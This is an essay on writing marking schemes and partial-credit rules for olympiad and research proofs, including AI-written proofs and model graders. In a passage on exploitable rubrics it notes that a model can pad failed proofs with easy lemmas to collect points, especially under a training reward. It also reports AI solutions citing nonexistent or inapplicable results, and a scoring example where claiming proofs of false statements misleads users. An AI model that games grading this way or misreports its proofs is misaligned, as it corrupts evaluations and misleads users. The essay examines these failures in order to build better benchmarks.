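Some problems have few sensible items, and Chen tells captains not to worry about this. The scheme for one USEMO geometry problem begins with a note that most solutions are worth 0 or 7. Inventing milestones for such a problem would only give graders more to disagree about.

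### Normal scripts and odd ones

A marking scheme should tell graders how to score most scripts, but Chen warns against trying to cover them all. Someone will always find a completely different solution or make an outlandish mistake, and a captain who tries to imagine every case ends up with a long scheme that still misses some. Graders pass the scripts that the scheme doesn't cover to the captain, who decides each score.

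A single captain rules on unusual scripts so that they are scored consistently. If five graders each made up their own rule for conditional proofs, similar scripts would get different scores. A captain may be too strict or too lenient, but will at least be so with everyone. This depends on unusual scripts being rare. Otherwise, the captain becomes the only grader and the scheme is hardly used.

ProofBench handles unusual proofs another way. Its experts treated each scheme as a detailed guide to the expected solution rather than a checklist, and used their own judgment to credit valid alternatives. To keep their decisions consistent, two experts first graded the same 108 solutions independently, three for each of 36 problems, then discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. This spreads the work over more people, but it requires a second reading of every solution in the trial, and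 new kinds of unusual proof can still appear later.

### Schemes written before anyone sees a script

IMO markers, called coordinators, have a harder job because they must finish the marking scheme before they see any students' work. Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, described both years in a blog post, *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025).

Problem 5 in 2024 was about a snail called Turbo, who has to cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top and remembers where it was. Students had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across, which is three.

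Before writing the scheme, the coordinators classified every strategy that achieves this number. All of them fit a structure the team named the "happy triangle". Chen calls the classification essential to the marking. Coordinators normally have to guess which solutions students will find, but here they knew in advance what every correct strategy would look like.

The first draft still took nearly a whole day. It had items A to K, but for almost all scripts only G and H mattered. G was worth one point for the main idea of the easier case, and H was worth one point for the main idea of the harder case. Most solutions scored 0, 1 or 7.

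The coordinators found items G and H difficult to word. After a day together they agreed on what the items meant, but a short description would not have covered every possible solution, so they settled on long, clumsy wording that was mathematically exact. Chen prepared most of an appendix with figures, but still spent much of several meetings with team leaders explaining the two items. People who have drafted a scheme together are poor judges of whether it is clear, so somebody who was not involved should try to use it before marking starts. This is especially important if a model will do the grading, because nobody will be there to explain the figures.

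Problem 3 in 2025 caused different trouble. It concerned functions on the positive integers that satisfy a divisibility condition, and students had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never more than cn. Most correct solutions passed through the same milestones, and Chen thought the scheme weighted them reasonably. But the coordinators spent a long time arguing about a deduction that Chen thinks no script ever needed, and they didn't prepare for three situations that did come up:

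- a student proves that f(p) = 1 for large primes p, but only under an extra assumption;
- a student's value of c is too low because of a small, fixable slip in a calculation;
- a student's example of a function is correct except for the single value f(2) = 8.

The last two are errors in otherwise complete solutions, a type on Chen's list. Real scripts help most with such errors, because the particular slips are hard to foresee even though the type is predictable. Reading a few dozen scripts would probably have shown which slips were common and that the disputed deduction was unnecessary.

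Before writing a marking scheme for AI proofs, the drafter can have several models attempt the problem. The models should come from more than one family, because a scheme based on one model's attempts may cover that model's mistakes well but leave graders without guidance on the mistakes other models make.

### Schemes written by a model

A captain can spend several days on one problem, which is too slow for a collection of hundreds. Ma and colleagues therefore had a language model write the schemes for ProofBench. They based its instructions on Chen's guidance and asked for separate lists of what earns points, what earns nothing, and what loses points. At least 4 of the 7 points had to go to the main ideas, and the model had to treat the official solution as correct.

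One result is the scheme for problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which is to prove that a polynomial P has a nonreal root. P has no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and every polynomial of a fixed degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient.

The official proof assumes that all the roots are real and picks k + 1 of them. Leaving out each root in turn gives k + 1 polynomials of degree k, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves k − 1 positions, so two of the polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same position. This gives a polynomial of lower degree with two neighbouring zero coefficients, which is impossible when the roots are real and distinct.

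The machine-written scheme follows this proof step by step, awarding 1, 2, 2 and 2 points. It gives nothing for merely stating theorems or checking examples, as Chen would want. It also accepts two proofs of the last step, but both come from the reference solution.

The machine-written scheme gives much more credit for unfinished work than the USEMO scheme does. A student who stops after finding the two polynomials with a zero in the same place gets 3 points, and one who completes everything except the last step gets 5. Under the USEMO scheme for the divisor problem, no unfinished solution gets more than 3. The machine-written scheme's deductions are also less specific. It takes off a point for "minor gaps" and gives a single example, while the USEMO scheme lists specific mistakes, such as believing that every power of 2 works.

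The machine-written scheme also contains a conflict. A partial proof of the last step earns 1 of its 2 points, so a student who got everything else right would score 6. But another rule limits the score to 5 if the last step is flawed. A proof can easily be both partial and flawed, so two careful graders following the scheme could give it different scores. An editor can find such conflicts by writing a sample answer for each possible total and scoring it under every rule.

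### How good the machine-written schemes were

Two experts rated the schemes from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the scheme was completely wrong, and a 1 meant it seemed reasonable but did not define its point values well. A 2 meant it was mostly correct but could be better in its details, for example by covering corner cases. A 3 meant it was as good as an expert's.

The team first compared marking schemes written by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 18 problems, and the experts preferred Gemini's. It then tested on 36 problems whether Gemini wrote better schemes after seeing examples of human schemes from USEMO. The examples did not help. One expert preferred the schemes written without examples in 13 cases and those written with them in 10, and the other expert's counts were 17 and 8.

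Ma and colleagues report that 35 of 36 schemes from this second round got a 2 or a 3 from both experts. Most were therefore usable drafts, but the figure doesn't show that they matched human work, because it combines the 2s and 3s. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the finished collection to be reasonable and of high quality. If that share holds for all 145 problems, roughly 22 have a scheme that didn't meet that standard.

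The experts' comments are more useful to a drafter than the ratings. The most serious fault, in the experts' view, was that many schemes gave partial credit for stating a lemma, a definition or a formula without a proof or any sign of why it mattered. Several schemes also deducted points for small calculation errors, although the instructions forbade it.

The experts also faulted the schemes for tying partial credit to the steps of the official solution. Their example was problem 1 of USEMO 2024, where students had to prove a bound. The human scheme awarded points for how strong a bound the student could justify, while the machine-written ones awarded them for steps in the official proof. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that some quantity is at least 10, and a student proves by a new method that it is at least 8. A scheme like the human one would give some credit for this weaker result,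 but one like the machine-written ones might give none because the student completed none of the listed steps.

Chen's list of things to look for already includes weaker results. The experts suggested asking for them explicitly in the instructions, with an example of awarding points for a weaker bound. That may help, but the model still has to work out which weaker results a solver could reach, and the official solution often contains no hint of them.

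*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) also derived marking schemes automatically from reference solutions, and reports that this brought a model grader's scores closer to human scores. Later work suggests that such schemes can still be too rigid, even with more reference solutions and a newer model. For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team used the method of Ma and colleagues, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview several reference solutions per problem. Some of the resulting schemes excluded small variations on valid approaches, and the team had to revise most of them significantly by hand. For an earlier university contest, two experienced team members had written all ten schemes themselves.

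This is hard to compare with the better-sounding 85% that Ma and colleagues report, because the two teams used and judged their schemes differently. The ProofBench experts could depart from a scheme when it didn't fit a proof, so a rigid scheme did limited harm. MathArena used models for its first round of grading, and they followed the text more literally. Experts also rated the ProofBench schemes by reading them, whereas the MathArena team discovered some faults only after grading. The team found that small phrasing problems had often misled the model graders and were a major source of disagreement with the human scores.

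## Setting the rules for partial credit

Graders need to know how a rubric's items combine into a score, as well as how many points each item is worth. Olympiad schemes often use rules other than adding up the points, and the choice of rule can change who wins.

### The gap between solved and unsolved

Olympiad graders first decide whether the student has essentially solved the problem. If so, the script gets 5 to 7 points, and if not, it gets 0 to 2. *Contest Rules FAQs*, Chen's page about American contests, lists what the scores usually mean at the USAMO:

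| Score | What the student has done |
|---|---|
| 7 | Solved the problem |
| 6 | Made a tiny slip that they could repair |
| 5 | Left a small gap or made a mistake that isn't central |
| 2 | Made a lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Made significant, non-trivial progress |
| 0 | Done busy work or special cases, or just written a lot |

Scores of 3 and 4 are rare. Graders use them for some two-part problems and for strange cases, such as when a student came so close to a solution that the grader can't see why they didn't finish. A student's total is therefore about 7 times the number of problems they solved, plus or minus a small amount that Chen calls "pocket change".

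Chen describes several alternatives to simply adding up points. If a problem has two halves, a scheme may give 2 points for either half but 7 for both, which graders call "2 + 2 = 7". Chen has also seen 3 + 5 = 7 and 1 + 1 = 7. Schemes often count only the best item or the largest deduction, as the divisor scheme does. The deduction for omitting a step also doesn't have to equal the credit for proving that step alone. An otherwise complete proof may lose a point for omitting the easy base case of an induction, while a student who proves only that case may get nothing.

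Even a scheme that adds points can leave a gap between partial and full credit. The scheme for a hard geometry problem at USEMO 2020 has four "totally additive" items worth 1, 1, 2 and 0 points. But a student who earns all four has solved the problem, and so gets 7 points instead of the 4 that the items add up to.

### Two scripts under two rules

The divisor problem from USEMO 2021 shows how much these rules matter. Suppose Nina proves only that one of the factors is a square, worth 2 points, and that m is 1 or 3, worth 3 points. Omar finishes the problem but makes two mistakes, each with a one-point deduction. He never mentions that the seven values work, and he states without proof that 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when r = 3.

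If graders add and subtract everything, Nina gets 2 + 3 = 5 and Omar gets 7 − 1 − 1 = 5. Under the official rule, Nina gets 3 for her best item, and Omar gets 6 because he loses only one point.

Suppose a second problem has a similar scheme, and Nina and Omar each do as well on it as on the first. A third student, Priya, solves one of the two problems perfectly and leaves the other blank.

| Student | Problems essentially solved | Total if everything is added | Total under the official rule |
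|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Priya | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Nina | 0 | 10 | 6 |

With addition, Nina ties for first place without having solved anything. Under the official rule, she comes last.

Adding 2 and 3 is unfair in one respect, because Nina used the square to prove that m is 1 or 3, so she gets credit twice for the same step. A designer who meant the points to be added would give the later step 1 point instead of 3. That would leave 4 points for the rest of the proof, which takes only a few lines. To avoid giving those lines so many points, the designer would have to move some to the earlier steps, which would raise Nina's score again.

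Rubrics for AI proofs often divide a fixed number of points among milestones. The judging prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* tells the model to divide 7 points, with at least 4 for the main ideas, as in the ProofBench schemes. Nina would probably get at least 4, since only routine work is left. The schemes that Mahdavi and colleagues generate must also have items that total exactly 7. The experts who reviewed the machine-written schemes for Ma and colleagues noticed that adding up to 7 doesn't match published contest schemes, but thought whether this was acceptable depended on what the scores were for.

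### The case for strictness

Chen prefers strict schemes because the result of a contest should depend on who solved more problems, and as little as possible on who wrote the schemes. In one of Chen's examples, Alice solves problem 1 for 7 points. Bob solves nothing but beats her because his partial marks on problems 1 and 3 total more than 7.

In another example, Alice solves problems 1 and 2 and gets 14 points. Bob solves problems 1 and 3 and gets 19, because the captain for problem 2, "a softie", gives him 5 points for unfinished work. Both students solved two problems, so Bob's lead comes entirely from that captain's generosity. Chen has seen cases like this many times.

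A low limit on credit for unfinished solutions makes it less likely that a student who has solved nothing will outscore a student with one perfect solution, but doesn't rule it out. If an unfinished solution can earn at most 2 points, the first student needs partial credit on four problems to come out ahead. If it can earn 5, two problems are enough.

Chen makes a second argument in the blog post *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024). Marking schemes resemble those of earlier years, so students and coaches learn what earns points. Chen calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it would encourage a student to do anything other than solve as many problems as possible. A beginner might work through n = 1, 2 and so on with no intention of solving the problem. An experienced student might give up on solving the hardest problem and search it for easy points. Chen's example is from the 2018 IMO, where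 students got a point for proving that a certain number could not be zero. Chen is a coach and does not want to have to tell students to look for such points.

The same post defends the tradition of giving no credit for unfinished coordinate calculations. Suppose two students see that coordinates could in principle solve a geometry problem. One realises that the algebra would take too long and drops the idea. The other fills five pages, gets stuck and writes that the result follows by simplifying. Partial credit would reward the second student, who showed worse judgement.

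### The case for generosity

The usual argument for generous partial credit is that very low scores discourage students. Chen understands this concern but worries about score inflation, and only grudgingly accepts some easy points on problems 1 and 4. Chen would prefer to set four problems a day instead of three, with two of them easy, so that weaker students have a second chance to solve something.

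A good argument for partial credit is that it records differences that a strict scheme loses. Problem 6 at the 2025 IMO was extremely hard. Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on it, while 45 got 1 point and 10 got between 2 and 5. Without partial credit, the organisers would have learned almost nothing from the problem about the 55 students in between.

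Countries and contests weigh these arguments differently, and Chen attributes the standards partly to national culture. The Romanian Masters in Mathematics and the IMO give more credit for unfinished work than American contests do, and USEMO is stricter than the IMO about keeping such scores at 2 or below. Chen has also noticed more IMO schemes that divide the 7 points into pieces and add them up.

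A contest's reputation for strict or generous marking is a poor guide to how any single problem is marked. The scheme for problem 3 at the 2025 IMO was so harsh that Chen, who was marking it, had to call over the problem captain several times to assure a team leader that it really was that strict. A designer who borrows a contest's marking schemes therefore needs to check how generous each one is.

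### Which arguments apply to AI systems

The argument about information applies to language models, unlike the worry about discouragement. It applies especially to problems that no system can solve yet, because if every system scores 0, the test can't show whether any of them is getting closer.

In 2025, partial credit for unfinished proofs hinted that models would soon improve. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing the best of four attempts, solved one of that year's IMO problems and got significant partial credit on two others that were rated easier. The MathArena team thought the gap to full credit on those two was not very large and that models could improve a lot. Models did improve a lot on the USAMO, where the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% and, a year later, Dekoninck and colleagues reported 98.2% for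 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 2026 contest. This is only one case, and little of the forecast can be attributed to partial credit.

Very small scores are less informative. On one of the hardest problems of the 2025 USAMO, OpenAI's o3-mini got half a point out of 7 for a largely incomplete solution that began in roughly the right direction. Epoch AI did not consider this meaningful progress.

Generous partial credit makes the most sense for research problems, because a result that leaves the main question open can still be useful. *PACE* (2026), a paper about an AI system that explores conjectures, scores proofs from 0 to 7 and gives 3 or 4 for a substantial partial result that is still missing an essential part. A proof of the core result with small, repairable gaps gets 5 or 6. Graders give one overall score instead of adding up items, so a system can't reach 4 by collecting easy observations.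 The drawback is that graders have to decide what counts as substantial, although each problem has its own criteria to help them.

A test that reports how many problems a system can solve needs much less partial credit. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO problems, with 7 points on each of the first five and 0 on the sixth, so any reasonable rule for partial credit would have given the same total.

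*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives guidelines for scoring 60 proof problems that leave a gap between 1 and 6. A correct proof gets 7, an almost correct one 6, a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results 1, and a worthless one 0, though the experts could still use any whole number from 0 to 7. When the team used the four categories to test model graders, it calculated that even a perfect grader would be off by an average of 3.9% of the scale, or about a quarter of a point. This loss is small compared with the 5-point error that results from confusing an almost correct proof with a mostly incorrect one, which is the greater risk.

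Chen's argument about exploitable rubrics applies more strongly to AI than to students. A student who hunts for easy points has less time to solve the problem, but a model can add a dozen easy lemmas to a failed proof in almost no extra time, and a developer who has read the marking schemes can instruct it to do so. The problem gets worse if the score is also used as a training reward.

### What an average hides

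Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 51.2% on the 2026 USAMO, or about 21.5 out of 42 points. A model could get almost the same total from three perfect proofs and three failures, or from six unfinished proofs worth 3 or 4 points each.

A gap in the scale narrows the possibilities. Suppose that a system essentially solves k of N problems, that each of these scores between 5 and 7, and that each of the others scores at most 2. Its total T must then satisfy

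5k ≤ T ≤ 7k + 2(N − k).

With six problems and a total of 21.5, k must be between about two and four, so the system can't have reached that total with unfinished proofs alone. In general, if unfinished proofs can earn at most c points out of 7, a system that solves nothing can average up to c/7, which is 29% when c is 2 and 57% when c is 4.

Partial credit can give a high score to a model that never commits to an answer. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test gives models false statements to prove and awards 3 points for recognising that the statement is false. A model gets 2 points if it admits that it can't prove the statement or has changed it, 1 if it changes the statement without saying so, and 0 if it claims a proof. A model that always said it couldn't prove the statement would score 66.7%, and none of the open models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested did better than that.

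On the August 2026 questions, GPT-6 Astra recognised the false statement in 77 of its 168 answers and said in the other 91 that it couldn't find a proof. Together, the 168 answers are worth about 82% of the available points. A model that recognised 138 false statements and claimed to have proved the other 30 would also get 82%, even though it would mislead its user in more than one answer in six and GPT-6 Astra never did.

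A contest needs one total to rank its students, but a benchmark can publish more than one number. The simplest solution is to report how many problems each system essentially solved and, separately, its average score on the rest. Three perfect proofs and three zeros would appear as 3 solved with an average of 0 on the others, while six half-proofs would appear as 0 solved with an average of 3.5. Designers can then give generous partial credit without making half-proofs look like complete proofs.

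### Rules to write down

Chen lets captains combine points in whatever way suits the problem, as long as they state the method. A marking scheme should answer at least the following questions.

The scheme should specify whether an unfinished solution gets the total points for all the items it earns or only the points for the highest-scoring one. If two halves of a proof are worth 2 points each, it should also specify the score for both together.

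One USEMO scheme from 2019 adds deductions together, taking off 1 point for a wrong answer, 1 for a minor error and 2 for a more serious error that is easy to fix. A complete solution with all three faults would get 3, the same as Nina's unfinished one. A designer who adds deductions but wants to keep the gap between complete and unfinished solutions should set a minimum of 5 for any solution that is essentially complete.

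A rubric should set the maximum score for an unfinished solution. A limit of 2 points suits a test that counts solved problems, while 4 is more useful on research problems. The rubric should also state any exceptions. For example, an easy geometry problem from USEMO 2019 required students to prove that two lines were perpendicular and then finish the solution. The scheme gives 5 points for proving perpendicularity alone, because the rest is much easier.

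USEMO usually gives no credit for special cases unless the ideas lead to a full solution or the cases make up a substantial fraction of the problem. Graders could disagree about what is substantial, so the scheme should name the cases students are likely to try, as the divisor scheme does.

**Do conditional results count?** Suppose a student assumes without proof that one of the factors in the divisor problem is a square, and correctly deduces that m is 1 or 3. The scheme gives 3 points for proving that m is 1 or 3, but doesn't say whether a conditional proof qualifies. Giving all 3 points would be too generous, because the student has assumed the hardest step. A sensible rule is to give credit only for the remaining work, and only if the student states the assumption. This student would then get at most 1 point.

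## Deciding what a proof may leave out

A gap in a proof is easy to find when the student states the assumption. Most gaps are harder to see, because every proof leaves out steps and writers rarely point them out. A rubric has to specify which omissions a reader should accept and which should lower the score.

In the factoring argument for the divisor problem, the solver proves that one of the factors is a perfect square, then uses the fact that 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when r = 3. The table shows how many points an otherwise complete solution loses under the USEMO scheme.

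| What the solver does | Example | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a routine check | Never mentions that the seven values work | 1 |
| Misses an easy case | Leaves out n = 1 | 0 |
| Cites a known theorem | Uses Mihăilescu's theorem to show that 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when r = 3 | 0 |
| Asserts a minor claim without proof | States the same fact about 2ʳ + 1 without a reason | 1 |
| Makes a false claim | Claims that every power of 2 works | 1 |

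The solution loses just one point for not proving that 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when r = 3, because the proof is short. If 2ʳ + 1 = k², then 2ʳ = (k − 1)(k + 1), so k − 1 and k + 1 are both powers of 2. They differ by 2, so they must be 2 and 4, which makes r = 3.

A solver who asserts without proof that one of the factors is a square has skipped the main idea, so the scheme treats the solution as unfinished instead of listing a deduction for the gap. Other omissions fall in between. For an easy geometry problem from 2019, Chen reproduces a scheme that gives 4 of 7 points to a solution that is complete except that it doesn't justify a spiral similarity (a rotation combined with a change of scale).

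The same type of omission can be trivial in one proof and fatal in another. Leaving out the case n = 1 can be harmless, but in a *QEDBENCH* problem about arbitrary graphs, models left out the difficult case by assuming that the graph was finite so that their induction would end. False claims vary as much in severity. A student who wrongly says that 64 works at the end of a good proof has made a slip, whereas one AI solution to First Proof's probability problem relied on a lemma to which the referees found a counterexample.

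### When a citation can replace a proof

A proof may cite Mihăilescu's theorem, even though it is far harder than the divisor problem and nobody proved it until 2002, because the theorem is true and the reader can look it up. The USEMO scheme also lets a solution state as well known that certain Fermat numbers (numbers such as 2¹⁶ + 1) are prime and that the next one is not.

AI systems often cite theorems that don't do the job. Abouzaid and colleagues describe several ways in which this happened in First Proof's second batch:

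- **The source doesn't contain the result.** Two solutions to the probability problem relied on two lemmas that the cited papers don't contain. The referees of one solution noted that a slightly weaker version of one lemma is a form of an open conjecture.
- **The source proves something weaker.** A solution to the problem about a stochastic differential equation cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The difference was the main difficulty of the problem.
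- **The theorem doesn't apply.** One system tried to solve a problem about Möbius bands with a published theorem about maps that preserve lengths, but the maps in the problem change them.
- **The solution doesn't show how to apply the theorem.** A solution about von Neumann algebras cited a paper for its main technical step and gave no hint of how to get from the paper to the claim.

Failing to credit the person who discovered a lemma is a different fault from leaving a gap, because the proof is still complete if the system proves the lemma correctly. A bad citation in place of a proof does leave a gap, so when a system cites a theorem instead of proving it, graders have to check whether the source contains the theorem and whether the proof meets the theorem's conditions.

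### How much mathematicians disagree

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 109 research mathematicians on whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown a reason that others had given for rejecting it.

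This suggests that many of them had noticed the problem but thought it didn't matter. A rubric can settle such disagreements by telling graders which standard to use, but that doesn't help with the overlooked errors that Dekoninck and colleagues found.

Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. In a seminar talk, Giaquinto (2016) argued that the data don't rule out an objective standard of proof. A rubric designer doesn't have to settle this, because graders who apply different standards will give different scores even if an objective standard exists.

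How much mathematicians disagree also depends on the argument. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. They largely agreed on typical proofs. Inglis and colleagues used only one argument, so their result may not apply to most proofs.

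Mathematicians who agree that a proof is valid may still disagree about its other qualities. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked mathematicians to assess one proof's aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and found widespread disagreement on all four. A rubric item that gives a point if the proof is "sufficiently precise" is therefore likely to produce inconsistent scores, and it is safer to list the steps that the proof must include.

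Geometry rubrics need an extra rule because proofs often rely on a figure. Dimmel and Herbst, in *What Details Do Teachers Expect From Student Proofs?*, found that secondary teachers expect different details for steps that follow from written statements than for facts shown in a diagram. None of the AI solutions to First Proof's Möbius band problem included a figure, although mathematicians in that field need one to follow the constructions. The rubric should state which facts an author can take from a figure, and whether an author who supplies no figure must prove them.

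### Giving credit for what the author must know

Graders also consider who wrote the proof. In *How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Engelke Infante and Weber, 2018), nine mathematicians at one American university read proofs of three elementary propositions. Each proof had a complete version and a shortened one that left out small details, such as the definition of a new variable. One proposition was that there are 100 consecutive integers, none of which is prime. The proof uses the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, because 101! + j is divisible by j for every j from 2 to 101.

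The interviewers first presented the shortened proofs as a colleague's lecture material and asked whether they were correct. They then presented both the shortened and complete proofs as a student's work and asked for marks out of 10.

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) reanalysed the interviews. All nine mathematicians could follow the shortened proofs. Most accepted them from a colleague but were more critical when they thought a student had written them. One would have accepted the shortened proof about consecutive integers from a student in a real analysis course, but found it less convincing from a beginner. Three would have been more lenient in an exam than on homework.

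The study was small, and more than the author's identity changed. The mathematicians always saw the "colleague's" version first, and they judged it as a lecture rather than as coursework. Still, their explanations show that they thought a lecturer might leave a gap on purpose to give students something to work out, while a student might not know how to fill it.

Graders sometimes excuse a gap because they infer that the student understands the missing step. One mathematician didn't mind a jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", because somebody who had written the rest "wouldn't say it without understanding it". In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, Moore (2016) had four professors score six student proofs out of 10 and later re-evaluate three of them. According to Davies and colleagues, those professors frequently referred to the student's understanding as well as the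 text. Researchers do something similar with each other's work. *Hinging Prejudices and Stereotypes in Mathematics* describes how an author's reputation can affect how many checks readers make before trusting a result.

Teachers have a good reason to give credit for easy steps that a student leaves out, since they want to know what the student has learned. It is also fairly safe to assume the student could fill in those steps, because a person who can do the hard parts of a proof can usually do the easy ones.

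An AI's proof may state without justification that n is even when n² is even, because any competent reader can fill in this step. Deducting a point for the omission would be pedantic. A strong model can obviously prove the step too, but the grader doesn't need to consider what the model knows, since the omission is acceptable whoever wrote the proof.

The author's presumed knowledge affects the score only when the reader can't fill in a missing step, and AI systems have been least trustworthy on those steps. One First Proof solution explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1, a detail no mathematician needs. In the matroid problem, another system presented the crucial step as a fact from the literature, but one of its citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true. They might have assumed that a respected colleague had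 an unpublished proof, but they had no reason to assume this about an AI system.

Giving a strong model the benefit of the doubt because of its reputation would also make comparisons between models circular, since the reputation would raise the score that is supposed to test it. First Proof prevented this by hiding the names of the systems.

A designer who wants to know whether a model understands a step it skipped can ask for the missing argument and score the answer separately. The original proof's score should not change, because the proof's readers won't have that answer.

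### First Proof's test for a minor gap

A grader may need some time to fill a gap that turns out to be harmless. Under the rule First Proof's editors gave referees, a gap or error is minor if the referee would trust a mathematician with the relevant knowledge to fix it, with "no need to review their correction". Otherwise it is major, and the solution fails.

The test resembles a decision that journal referees already make. It also separates whether a claim is true from whether the proof is nearly finished. The missing claim in the matroid solution was probably true, but the referees couldn't have left someone else to prove it without checking the result. By contrast, one solution to the Möbius band problem passed with an unclear step, which turned out to follow immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks.

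Whether a gap counts as minor depends heavily on the referee. The mathematicians who set the computability problem took several days to find their solution, but one referee said that an expert who knew certain recent papers well could solve it in a few hours. Such an expert might consider a gap minor when another logician would want to see the correction.

Knowing less can also make a referee too lenient. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error in the solution that confused "everywhere" with "almost everywhere". A referee who doesn't see the difficulty may be sure that a specialist could resolve it.

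Referees also differ in how confident they need to be. In the study by Inglis and colleagues, the mathematicians who rejected the calculus argument were more confident than those who accepted it. If this holds more generally, a test that requires high confidence to pass a proof will fail some proofs that the same people would have accepted if asked a yes-or-no question.

A designer can reduce this dependence by requiring referees to write down the fix before they call a gap minor. Another referee can then check the fix, and a referee who can't write one learns that the gap was bigger than it looked. This takes extra time only when a referee wants to excuse a gap.

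The test also treats omissions and errors alike. A false lemma with an obvious correction counts as minor, just like a missing line. That makes sense for judging whether others can rely on the theorem, but a training rubric needs to distinguish the two so that a model doesn't get the same reward for a false statement as for a harmless omission.

### QEDBENCH: two rubrics for the same proofs

QEDBENCH shows how the choice of assumed reader affects a rubric. Five AI models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems in ten university subjects. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

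Each problem had two rubrics. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted them, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them. The expert rubric lets an author use standard graduate theorems and skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The course rubric treats the author as a student on the relevant course, and penalises using advanced theorems without deriving them.

Both use the six-tier scale from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.9. Under the experts' template, a proof whose only flaw is leaving something unexplained gets 0.9 and passes, while a proof with a small logical error gets 0.75 and fails.

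In one problem, every set of n/2 vertices in an n-vertex graph has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, where α is a positive constant. The solver is given k sets of at least (1 − α)n vertices each and must find a path that visits the sets in order. The proof tracks which vertices in each set such a path can reach. If it can reach n/2 vertices in one set, these have at least n/2 + αn neighbours. The next set leaves out at most αn vertices, so it contains at least n/2 of those neighbours, and the path can always continue.

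The first set can contain n/2 vertices only if α is at most 1/2. This bound follows from the condition on neighbours, because no set can have more than n neighbours. A solver who never mentions the bound gets 0.9 and passes under the expert rubric, while a solver who assumes it without saying where it comes from gets 0.75 and fails under the course rubric.

### How the scores changed

The experts used only the expert rubric and passed 67.7% of the proofs. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 86.4%, and GPT-5 Pro had a pass rate of 76.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the problems on differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. These models are now old, and the results for graders are more relevant here.

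Seven model graders scored the proofs under both rubrics. The table shows three of them. A "flawed" proof is one that the experts failed.

| Model grader | All proofs passed, expert rubric | Flawed proofs passed, expert rubric | Flawed proofs passed, course rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 35.1% |

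DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts' 67.7%, but this was partly because its errors cancelled out. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 of the 323 that the experts failed, and fail about 83 of the 677 that they passed.

Most of the graders scored proofs too high overall. The experts' average score was 0.795, compared with 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.855 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 0.878 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.901 for Llama 4 Maverick. Inflation was worst in combinatorics, where Llama's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen's were 0.30 too high. In the subjects where their scores were most inflated, DeepSeek-V3 was 0.20 too high and Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.18 too high.

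In complex analysis, though, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts did, and Grok 4 0.15 lower. The QEDBENCH team attributes this to unstated steps in standard contour integrals, which experts accept but these graders require to be written out. Applying a single correction for leniency across all subjects would widen the gap.

Switching to the course rubric had little effect on agreement. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Correlations for Gemini, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 fell by similarly small amounts. The team calls this "rubric insensitivity" and concludes that more detailed instructions would help little.

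The experiment doesn't establish this, because no human graded with the course rubric. If a proof correctly used an advanced theorem that the course doesn't cover, the experts would pass it, but a model that followed the course rubric perfectly would mark it down, and the comparison would count that as an error. Of the proofs that the experts passed, DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% with the expert rubric and 16.1% with the course rubric. The increase could come from grading mistakes or from applying the course rubric correctly. Experts would have to grade a sample under both rubrics to find out which.

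Individual cases are better evidence that model graders ignored instructions. Some "proofs" contained only the problem statement and an error message, because the model had failed to produce an answer. Experts gave these 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 or 0.5 for restating the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 to the proof that lacked a connectivity assumption, while experts gave it 0.5.

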